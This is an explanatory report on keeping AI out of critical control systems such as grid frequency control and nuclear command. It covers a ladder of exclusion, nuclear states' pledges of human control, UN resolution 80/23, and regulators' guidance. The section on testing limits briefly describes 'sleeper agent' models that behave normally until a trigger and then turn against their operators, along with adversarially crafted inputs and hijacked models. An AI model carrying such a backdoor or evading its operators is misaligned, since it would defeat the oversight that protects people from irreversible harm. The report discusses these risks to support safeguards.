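# Keeping AI Out of Critical Control Systems

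## What it means to keep AI out of a control loop

Keeping AI out of critical control systems is a safety strategy for systems that can do irreversible harm if misdirected. The usual examples are power grids, the command of nuclear weapons and the computers that store the most powerful AI models. Supporters would bar AI from these systems by rule, by design or by physical separation. Others would use AI to defend the systems or let it help the people who run them. The two sides disagree about AI's place in the control loop, the repeating cycle in which instruments measure a system, a person or program decides what to do, and an action changes the system.

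### A grid operator's loop

The generators on a large power grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which in North America should be 60 cycles per second (hertz). Frequency falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), explains how operators hold the frequency steady. Each operator manages one area of the grid, and metered power lines join that area to its neighbours.

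The loop starts with a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from equipment spread over a wide region. It measures the frequency, generator output, and flows to and from neighbouring areas, typically every two to six seconds.

A program for automatic generation control then makes the decision. It reduces the readings to one figure in megawatts (MW), the area control error, or ACE. Leaving aside small corrections for meter errors and clock drift, the formula is:

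ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that sets how much each area must contribute when the grid's frequency drifts. NERC gives the example of an area with a B of −50 that has bought 300 MW from its neighbours but is taking in 310 MW, while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The area is taking 10 MW too much. Because the frequency is slightly high, it must also hold back 5 MW, which cancels half of the shortfall. The ACE is −5, so the area should generate 5 MW more.

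The action is a signal to generators to raise or lower their output. These signals go out every two to four seconds, according to *Automatic generation control*, an overview from IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The generators respond, the readings change and the cycle starts again.

Other loops run alongside this one. Each generator has a governor, which works much like cruise control in a car, reacting to the local frequency within seconds without any outside signal. Governors only halt a fall in frequency, and automatic generation control then brings it back to 60 hertz over one to ten minutes. Dispatchers make further adjustments by hand. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same arrangement in general terms in its guide to industrial security. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which compares them with a target and sends commands to actuators such as valves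 and breakers. NIST also points out that people may be unable to act with the timing some processes need, so automatic controllers may be necessary. A modern grid needs some automation, but which type to use is an open question.

AI could enter the loop at any step. At the measurement step, a trained model could flag a faulty sensor or forecast where the frequency is heading. At the decision step, the classic program applies a fixed formula to the size of the error and its running total. Researchers are exploring reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, for the same job. At the action step, an AI agent (software that acts on its own initiative) could send the signals. AI could also advise the dispatcher from outside the loop, or an engineer could have used it years earlier to write the control program.

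Even a model used only for measurement can change the outcome. Suppose that in NERC's example a model "corrected" the frequency reading from 60.01 to 59.99 hertz. The same formula would then give an ACE of −15, and the program would call for three times as much extra power.

### The systems and their barriers

Grid controls are a form of operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and breakers. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. It is also a loop of measuring, deciding and acting, though a head of government or state makes the decision and the action may happen only once. Model weights, by contrast, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. For weights, the loop to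 protect is the one that checks access requests and grants or refuses them.

An exclusion is a deliberate rule or design that keeps AI out of some or all steps of a control loop. The exclusion zone is the set of systems and connections to which it applies. An air gap or a data diode can mark the edge of the zone. An air gap physically separates a system from every outside network, although people still carry files across on USB drives, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* notes. A data diode, also called a unidirectional gateway, is hardware that lets data out of a protected network and, according to NIST's *unidirectional gateway*, is physically unable to send any information back in. It therefore protects a power station, where the main fear is a hostile command coming in, much better than a store of model weights, where the main fear is data going out.

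Engineers commonly describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all.

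| Level | What it contains | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to spot significant deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Detecting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators |
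| 3: Site-wide supervision | Plant-wide management systems and stores of past data | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate IT systems | Improving workflows, including with language models and agents; analysing OT and IT data for threats |

The predictive models mostly run at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from lower levels. The grid operator's SCADA system sits at level 2 and reaches the generators through controllers at level 1. A regulator could use these levels to define an exclusion zone, for instance by barring AI from level 2 and below. However, the levels describe only where software runs, and a recommendation produced at level 4 can still change what happens at level 0 if an operator follows it.

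### The ladder of exclusion

Exclusion comes in degrees. From the strictest to the loosest, they are:

1. No AI at any stage. Engineers design, write and test the system without AI, and the running system contains none.
2. No AI at run time. Engineers may use AI to write or check the system, but no AI operates in it afterwards.
3. AI outside the protected network. A model reads exported data and has no connection back.
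4. AI that advises. A model gives recommendations to the people running the loop, who decide and enter any command themselves.
5. AI that acts under human approval. A model prepares a command, which takes effect once a person approves it.
6. AI that acts under supervision. A model issues commands on its own while a person watches and can step in.

Beyond the sixth rung AI acts with nobody watching, and no exclusion remains.

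The first two rungs differ over design-time AI, meaning AI used to write, test or verify a system that contains no AI when it runs. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) make the same distinction in their technical report on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems meant to prevent physical harm. They put AI that engineers use only during development in a separate usage class from AI inside the running safety system. They still count it as relevant to safety, which is reasonable because a coding tool's mistake can remain in the program after engineers stop using the tool.

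A system has run-time AI if an AI model executes while the control loop is running. If a model helps engineers choose two constants for the grid formula, and the engineers then fix those constants in the program, the running system contains no AI. A small trained model inside a level 1 controller is run-time AI, even if it stopped learning at the factory.

The third rung suits slow decisions. In a fictional case from CISA and its partners, a model warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves enough time to work from exported data alone. The model still has some influence even if a data diode blocks its commands, because people can act on its output. If its prediction is wrong, a crew may replace a sound part. ISO/IEC have a class for such indirect effects and give the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to respond.

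On the fourth rung, advisory use, that influence reaches the control room. The main weakness of this rung is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. An adviser needs no connection to the actuators. On the fifth rung, the model acts after approval and so does need one, which means a software fault or an intruder might send a command that nobody approved.

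Official scales do not always mark that step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* sets out five levels of AI use for civil nuclear plants. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1 covers uses that would not affect safety or control. At Level 2, a person vets the algorithm's recommendations and carries them out. At Level 3, the algorithm decides and operates under human oversight, and at Level 4 it does so without oversight. The scale has no separate level for a machine that carries out a command after a person approves it, or for AI used only in design.

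Military writers describe the upper rungs by the human's role. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Defense Department's 2012 description of a human "in the loop" as one who must select and authorise each target. More generally, a system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves the action, which is the fifth rung. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to start it, which is the sixth. With the human out of the loop, the system runs alone. The Association adds that states have no agreed definitions of how AI may serve in nuclear operations.

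The speed of a control loop limits which of these arrangements are possible. A signal every four seconds is 900 an hour, too many for a dispatcher to weigh individually. Grid operators are already on the loop, watching the area control error while a program sends the signals. If AI were added to that program and a human in the loop had to approve each signal, either the loop would have to slow down or the human would soon be approving signals by reflex.

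### Which "AI" a rule excludes

A ban on AI in control loops could cover very different software depending on how it defines AI. US law defines AI as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Read literally, that covers the grid program, which makes decisions that adjust generators to meet a human-set objective of 60 hertz. CISA and its partners use this definition, and they count even ladder logic (the simple switching rules in industrial controllers) as AI, along with some of the safety systems that shut down a dangerous process. A strict ban using this definition would remove equipment that the ban was meant to protect.

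The joint guidance therefore distinguishes several techniques. Fixed logic follows rules that an engineer wrote. Traditional statistical models fit formulas to data under stated assumptions. Machine learning derives its own model from data, without explicit programming. Large language models are machine-learning systems that respond to ordinary language, and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Agents also start actions themselves. The guidance concentrates on machine learning, large language models and agents because they raise harder safety and security questions.

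The NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy in much the same way. A reactor protection system that trips when a reading crosses a set limit counts as automation. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines when the system acts and what it does. This is the most useful boundary for an exclusion rule because an engineer can read a fixed rule and test it at its limits, which is much harder with a trained model. From here on, AI is used in the narrower sense of machine learning, including language models and agents.

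Even the narrower ban would cover tools that have long been in use. Infrastructure companies have used AI to predict events and spot anomalies for many years, according to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Generative models and agents are newer. A rule aimed only at them would need to exempt the older tools explicitly.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says on its web page *Super Intelligence* that both terms refer to the same technologies unless it indicates otherwise. AI companies, however, typically use "superintelligence" for a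 hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that the meaning was still unsettled in early December. Depending on the definition, a rule barring "super intelligence" from a reactor's controls might forbid even a simple fault detector or nothing that yet exists. A rule avoids this ambiguity if it describes the technique it bars.

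### Fencing a system and confining a model

Excluding AI from a critical system means keeping every AI out of it, whoever owns the AI, without limiting what any of them does elsewhere. Exclusion is easy to confuse with confinement, in which developers restrict one particular AI, for example by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to other programs. Confinement protects everything outside the sandbox from that model, but not from a different model that a vendor has built into a controller or that an attacker is using. The same barrier can sometimes serve both purposes, but this report is about exclusion.

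There are three positions on AI's role in a control loop. The first is to exclude AI from the loop. The second is AI-based defence, which uses AI to find flaws in a critical system, detect intrusions or respond to attacks. The third, advisory use, lies between them, with AI supplying analysis or recommendations and a person deciding and acting. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether isolation works, what its disadvantages are, whether companies and states can maintain it while competing with their rivals, and whether anyone can check that it holds.

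## What nuclear states and infrastructure regulators exclude today

Governments and regulators have so far excluded AI from very little. Seven nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but none has promised to keep AI out of NC3. The agencies that advise power companies and other infrastructure owners recommend keeping AI at a distance from the controls, but owners may ignore this advice. Binding laws mostly govern how companies build and supervise AI systems, and let the companies decide where to install them. None of these statements, recommendations or laws requires either of the top two rungs of the ladder, on which the running system contains no AI.

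### The nuclear promises

In January 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association has collected the statements governments have made since. They cover different parts of the control loop, although they sound alike.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the broadest commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The pledge extends from the satellites, radars and analysts that inform a leader to the crews who carry out an order, but it applies only to "critical" actions. Each government judges for itself which actions those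 are, and might not include the filtering of radar data before an analyst sees it.

The three governments' commitment sets out what people must do but does not limit the use of machines alongside them. A warning centre could run a trained model on every satellite image and still meet the commitment, as long as an officer confirms the alarm. The UK had been more open about this two months earlier, when its defence AI strategy promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which implies that AI may be used in them.

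The US government has since reworded its promise. The Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference keeps the human in the loop and adds "in all cases", but drops the reference to "all actions critical". The new wording allows no exceptions, but it may also require less. One person somewhere in the chain could satisfy it, whereas the old wording required a person at every critical action. Both versions cover ending nuclear use as well as starting it, so neither would let a machine call off a strike by itself.

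Congress put a narrower principle into law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person does, such as turning a key. A system that launched unless somebody stopped it would breach the policy, so the sixth rung is ruled out for launches. The principle does not cover the warnings and advice a president relies on, and "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

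In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their agreement is narrower still, because it covers only one step of the loop. It matters mainly because the two countries are rivals.

These commitments require people at different steps of a nuclear decision. Suppose a satellite detects a heat source that might be a missile. A model classifies it as a launch, a second program ranks the possible responses, the president picks one, and the order goes to a submarine crew. Under the Biden–Xi wording, only the president's choice has to be human. Section 1638 also covers the crew, because somebody must act to carry out the order. The 2022 commitment also requires people to take part in the classification and probably the ranking. Both programs could stay in place under all three commitments.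 This comparison doesn't address how much control a hurried approval gives.

The other nuclear-armed states have been vaguer. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This could cover a lot of equipment, but a person can be held responsible for what a machine did without having had any part in it. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that people have "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and that its top military and political leaders watch those forces strictly, which does not rule out a role for AI as well. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia had called human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "predictability" into international agreements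 because, it said, international law does not clearly define them. Negotiators would need some terms of this kind to write a rule with definite limits.

India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" could include choices short of use, such as raising the alert level. Pakistan said it supports meaningful human control over decisions on use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Like the three Western powers, it also endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. The *Blueprint* repeats the "informing and executing" wording. The Association lists no commitment from Israel or North Korea.

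| Commitment | Steps that people must control | Loosest rung the wording allows at those steps |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions on use | 5 (AI acts under approval), or 6 (under supervision) if watching counts as control |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | 5 |
| Section 1638 | Executing the president's decisions | 5 |
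| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | 5 |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Relevant weapons systems | 6 |
| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general | 6 |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | 5 |
| Pakistan | Decisions on use, and through the *Blueprint* the critical actions around them | 5, or 6 if watching counts as control |

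The rungs in the last column hardly vary, but the number of steps each commitment covers varies much more. A state has promised nothing about the steps its commitment leaves out. The major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle, according to the Association, so each will probably keep interpreting its own commitment as it likes.

Military planners see the most use for AI in the steps that the promises don't cover. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, compared how the United States, China and Russia discuss AI in nuclear command, and ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reproduces the results. American and Chinese sources stress better early warning and support for commanders' decisions. Russian sources mention faster threat detection, retaliation planning, and AI already in use for everyday decision support. Only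 that last item is evidence of AI in service, and the rest describes what AI could do. Still, these discussions make it hard to read the promises as implicitly excluding AI from the steps they don't mention.

India may come closest to excluding AI from nuclear command in practice. ORF, an Indian research institute, sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because its politicians control nuclear weapons so closely. No published rule requires this restraint, and ORF argues that India should not be rigid while its rivals adopt AI.

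### UN resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate promises into a common standard. It drafted a UN resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, as the UN General Assembly's entry for the draft shows. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is usually known as resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what should happen. In them the Assembly:

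1. demands that, until the world eliminates nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology";
2. urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that such systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell relevant forums, voluntarily, how they carry this out;
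3. stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures to ensure human control;
4. places the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

The first paragraph accepts that NC3 systems will contain AI. It is broader than the 2022 Western commitment because it covers all of NC3, with no exception for actions that are not critical. But it requires less of humans. A person who watches a system and can stop it exercises oversight, so the sixth rung would be acceptable almost everywhere. The only firm limit is on a machine starting a decision on nuclear use by itself. It is unclear whether a model would breach that limit by recommending a strike to a president who had not asked for advice.

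The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to its own record. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although most of them had already promised roughly what the resolution calls for.

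The Western powers did not object to human control. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they repeated their 2022 commitment but complained that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, where AI might help inspectors with verification, and not for NC3, where it might reduce false alarms. Japan, which abstained, also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

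Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. China's reasons resembled those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan argued that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored how differently states manage these systems and how much they disclose about them. India's position is harder to explain from the texts alone. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, found that the resolution and India's own statement both express the conviction that human judgment must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

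Some supporters had doubts too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of the committee debate, Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the resolution much less ambitious to win over nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland welcomed the resolution but thought that one paragraph confused ordinary digital faults with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. It also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and on what human control means for nuclear weapons. The last criticism is the most serious for anyone who wants an exclusion, because the resolution calls for human control without defining it.

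The resolution is not legally binding. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers opposed it anyway because even a non-binding text can create expectations about how they should behave. This seems more likely than a secret wish to automate launches, given that the United States, the United Kingdom and France restated their promise while voting no. The votes on a companion resolution about military AI in general support the same reading. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States backed an earlier version in 2024 but voted against it in 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. France and the United Kingdom did not oppose that resolution.

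Mexico assured delegates in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) that the resolution would set up no new process and cost nothing, but the companion resolution did lead to a meeting. Governments and campaign groups met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 for an "informal exchange" on military AI and international security, the first under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. At a conference in December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for those weapons to stay under human control, but the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

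### Advice to infrastructure owners

Two days after the Assembly's vote, CISA and its partner agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance goes further towards exclusion than any nuclear power has, and it covers specific techniques and connections, whereas the nuclear statements cover principles.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or an overheated boiler. They give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. The advice does not rule out using a language model to summarise an alarm log for an engineer, so it puts these models no lower than the fourth rung, advisory use. The agencies also do not advise against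 the small predictive models that some local controllers already run.

For control in general, the agencies advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This makes the fifth rung the normal arrangement and the sixth an exception that owners should limit. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person must intervene. The grid's generation signals go out too fast for a person to approve each one, so an owner who followed this advice would have to keep a learning program within tight limits or leave the job to the existing formula.

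The agencies favour a layout on the third rung, in which the OT network pushes data out to an AI system elsewhere without giving that system lasting access back in. Where data must cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. Their example is a maintenance model with read-only access to OT data, whose recommendations staff can feed into the normal process for approving changes. An attacker who took over such a model could mislead the maintenance crew but would not gain lasting access to the valves and breakers.

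Owners should first ask whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do the job. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the co-authors, advised adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Owners who go ahead should be able to switch from AI to ordinary automation or manual control, and should set performance thresholds below which that switch happens.

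Owners can also acquire AI without choosing to, because some OT devices now come with it built in. These devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies therefore advise owners to require vendors by contract to disclose AI features, explain where the models run and let the operator switch the features off. An owner who wanted to exclude AI strictly would need all of these terms and would still have to check that the vendor complied.

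The guidance is voluntary and ends with a disclaimer that it imposes no requirements. Several companies contributed to it, including BP and the security firms Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, so it probably reflects what industry could accept as well as what the agencies wanted.

Older safety rules may keep out more AI than the guidance does. The agencies acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, that auditors may not be able to trace an AI's decisions, and that most international AI standards suit office IT better than industrial equipment. A plant that must certify its shutdown system may therefore have to leave machine learning out of it, even though no regulator has written a rule against AI. This exclusion would weaken once engineers found a way to certify a trained model.

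### Binding rules in Europe and North America

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the main general law on the subject, permits AI in critical infrastructure. Its short list of banned practices, which includes some forms of social scoring, does not cover infrastructure control. The Act instead classifies AI as "high-risk" when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it. A person who can step in satisfies the oversight requirement, so the Act permits the sixth rung.

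The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover French nuclear forces. Components intended solely for cybersecurity also do not count as safety components, according to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the law). A company could therefore install AI solely to defend a power station's network without having to meet the high-risk duties that apply to safety components.

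The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European grid company has no obligations under the high-risk rules for AI in its safety systems, although older safety and cybersecurity laws still apply.

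In North America, NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards cover equipment whose loss or misuse could disrupt the grid within 15 minutes. Utilities must put electronic barriers around the more important systems, control who has access, and test and record changes to software. A machine-learning model inside the barrier must meet the same requirements as any other program. NERC also requires utilities to staff their control rooms with certified operators, but this rule does not require the operators to approve each command. The standards therefore restrict how an outside AI could reach the controls, but they do not stop utilities from installing AI themselves.

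Nuclear power regulators have older rules that come closer to exclusion. The NRC has long allowed only licensed operators to handle the controls that directly change a reactor's power. Regulators wrote that rule to keep out unqualified people, but it also makes it hard to give a learning system those controls. Reactor designs normally include fixed automatic shutdown systems. Under the NRC's cybersecurity guidance, reactor owners put safety systems behind one-way barriers such as data diodes, which suits AI on the third rung.

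The NRC has not banned AI from critical control systems. Its 2023 AI plan includes a scale of autonomy whose top level is an algorithm that runs without human oversight, and the agency wrote the plan so that its staff would be ready to review such proposals. In 2024 it joined the British and Canadian nuclear regulators in publishing advice for developers of AI for nuclear uses. Their approach was to judge each AI system's acceptability case by case, according to how much autonomy it has and what would happen if it failed.

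## The case for exclusion

Supporters of exclusion want governments and companies to go much further than current rules do. They come from several fields, among them arms control, military ethics and grid engineering, and they make four main arguments:

1. Some errors are irreversible, so one failure can outweigh any number of good decisions. Testing a learned system shows how it usually behaves, but cannot limit how badly it might behave in a situation nobody tested. AI should therefore stay out of loops in which a single error is final.
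2. Safeguards work because several people or devices would have to fail at the same time. Copies of one model have the same flaws and fail on the same inputs. Replacing separate checks with copies of one model leaves, in effect, a single check.
3. A model can misuse only what it can reach, and engineers can cut its connections without knowing its goals or who has hijacked it. Exclusion therefore protects a system even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.
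4. People take more care over decisions they must answer for, and others can question, correct or punish them. Nobody can hold a model to account in this way. Without AI in the loop, each decision belongs to an identifiable person.

### Rare errors and the limits of testing

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety when a single error can do permanent harm. Suppose a warning officer makes ten mistakes a year, all of which colleagues catch in time. A model makes only one such mistake a year, but each year it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error that nobody can undo. The model would do better on almost any test, yet over 50 years it has about a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The officer might carry a similar risk, so the case for exclusion depends on whether anyone can show that the risk is small enough.

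Testing alone cannot show this for very rare failures. If a system passes *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the designers of the Soviet nuclear command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Demonstrating even a rate of one failure in a million years would take about three million years of faultless running. Simulations are faster, but they help only if the simulated attacks resemble real ones, and nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

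Engineers can get around this limit when a system uses fixed rules, because they can read and check the rules, but they can't yet do this with a large trained model. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, lists three ways current models fail differently from rule-based systems: their workings are opaque, they can break down on data unlike their training data, and an enemy can craft inputs that fool them. Ordinary testing is especially weak against crafted inputs, because testers sample typical conditions while an enemy looks for the worst one. An enemy might also tamper with the model itself. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, from a think tank, describes "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then turn against their operators. Testers would find nothing wrong unless they happened on the trigger.

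This argument is weaker for small models, because researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. Engineers can also limit a model's output without understanding the model. On the grid, a fixed program could hold every correction below 20 megawatts, whatever the model calculated. A missile launch has no equivalent of a small correction, so the argument is strongest for all-or-nothing actions.

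### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three Cold War false alarms show how warning computers can fail and how people respond. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, reported a mass Soviet missile launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the same attack appeared at four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. Bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Officers found that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Software simulating an attack had somehow passed from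 a test into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of a missile attack on the United States. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. Early on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to start their engines.

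Officers at the command posts soon concluded that the data were false. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives the officers' reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and they differed from post to post. SAC still took 33 minutes to end its alert, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD then installed a program to catch the error. According to *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the program missed the error when it recurred on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again.

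On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm. His crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but they could not see any launches in the satellite's pictures. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) recounts that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing either. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

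These cases support the claim that testing misses rare errors. The designers had not foreseen any of the three causes, and in 1980 a fix written for a known error failed within days. But none of these systems used machine learning, so a ban on AI would not have prevented any of the alarms. The cases also do not show that a machine learning system would have done worse.

It is also unclear how close any of the alarms came to causing a war. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and many further steps stood between starting engines and attacking. But in 1985 GAO, the congressional audit office, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" to false warnings. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued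 that officers might have gone further if the alarms had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

Petrov's case is weaker evidence for exclusion than its fame suggests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which uses it to warn against AI, writes that he did not report the alert up the chain of command. But according to Podvig, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and Petrov reported that he judged it to be false. His superiors would probably have reached the same conclusion. Even if they had not, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

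The best evidence for exclusion is how people caught the errors. Random 2s and a five-missile attack looked wrong to anyone who knew what a real attack should look like. A model that merged all the sensor data into one plausible assessment could remove those clues. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) adds that phoning NORAD might not settle whether an alarm was real if nobody there knew how an AI had produced the picture on the screen. That inference from the 1980 case is reasonable, although no such failure has tested it.

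### Copies that fail together

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, because staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of one AI model, given the same order and the same data, would probably all have responded the same way.

Independent judgements make a safeguard stronger. Suppose three officers each mistake one false alarm in ten for a real one. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about only one false alarm in a thousand. If all three follow the same model, and it misclassifies one false alarm in ten, they will all be wrong a hundred times as often.

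*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) applies this reasoning to whole armed forces. A military is a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller ones and passes them down. An order to take an island eventually becomes an instruction to steer one ship to one position. The network depends on obedience, but officers and soldiers keep a little independence. They can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt or mistaken order does not automatically spread to everyone below.

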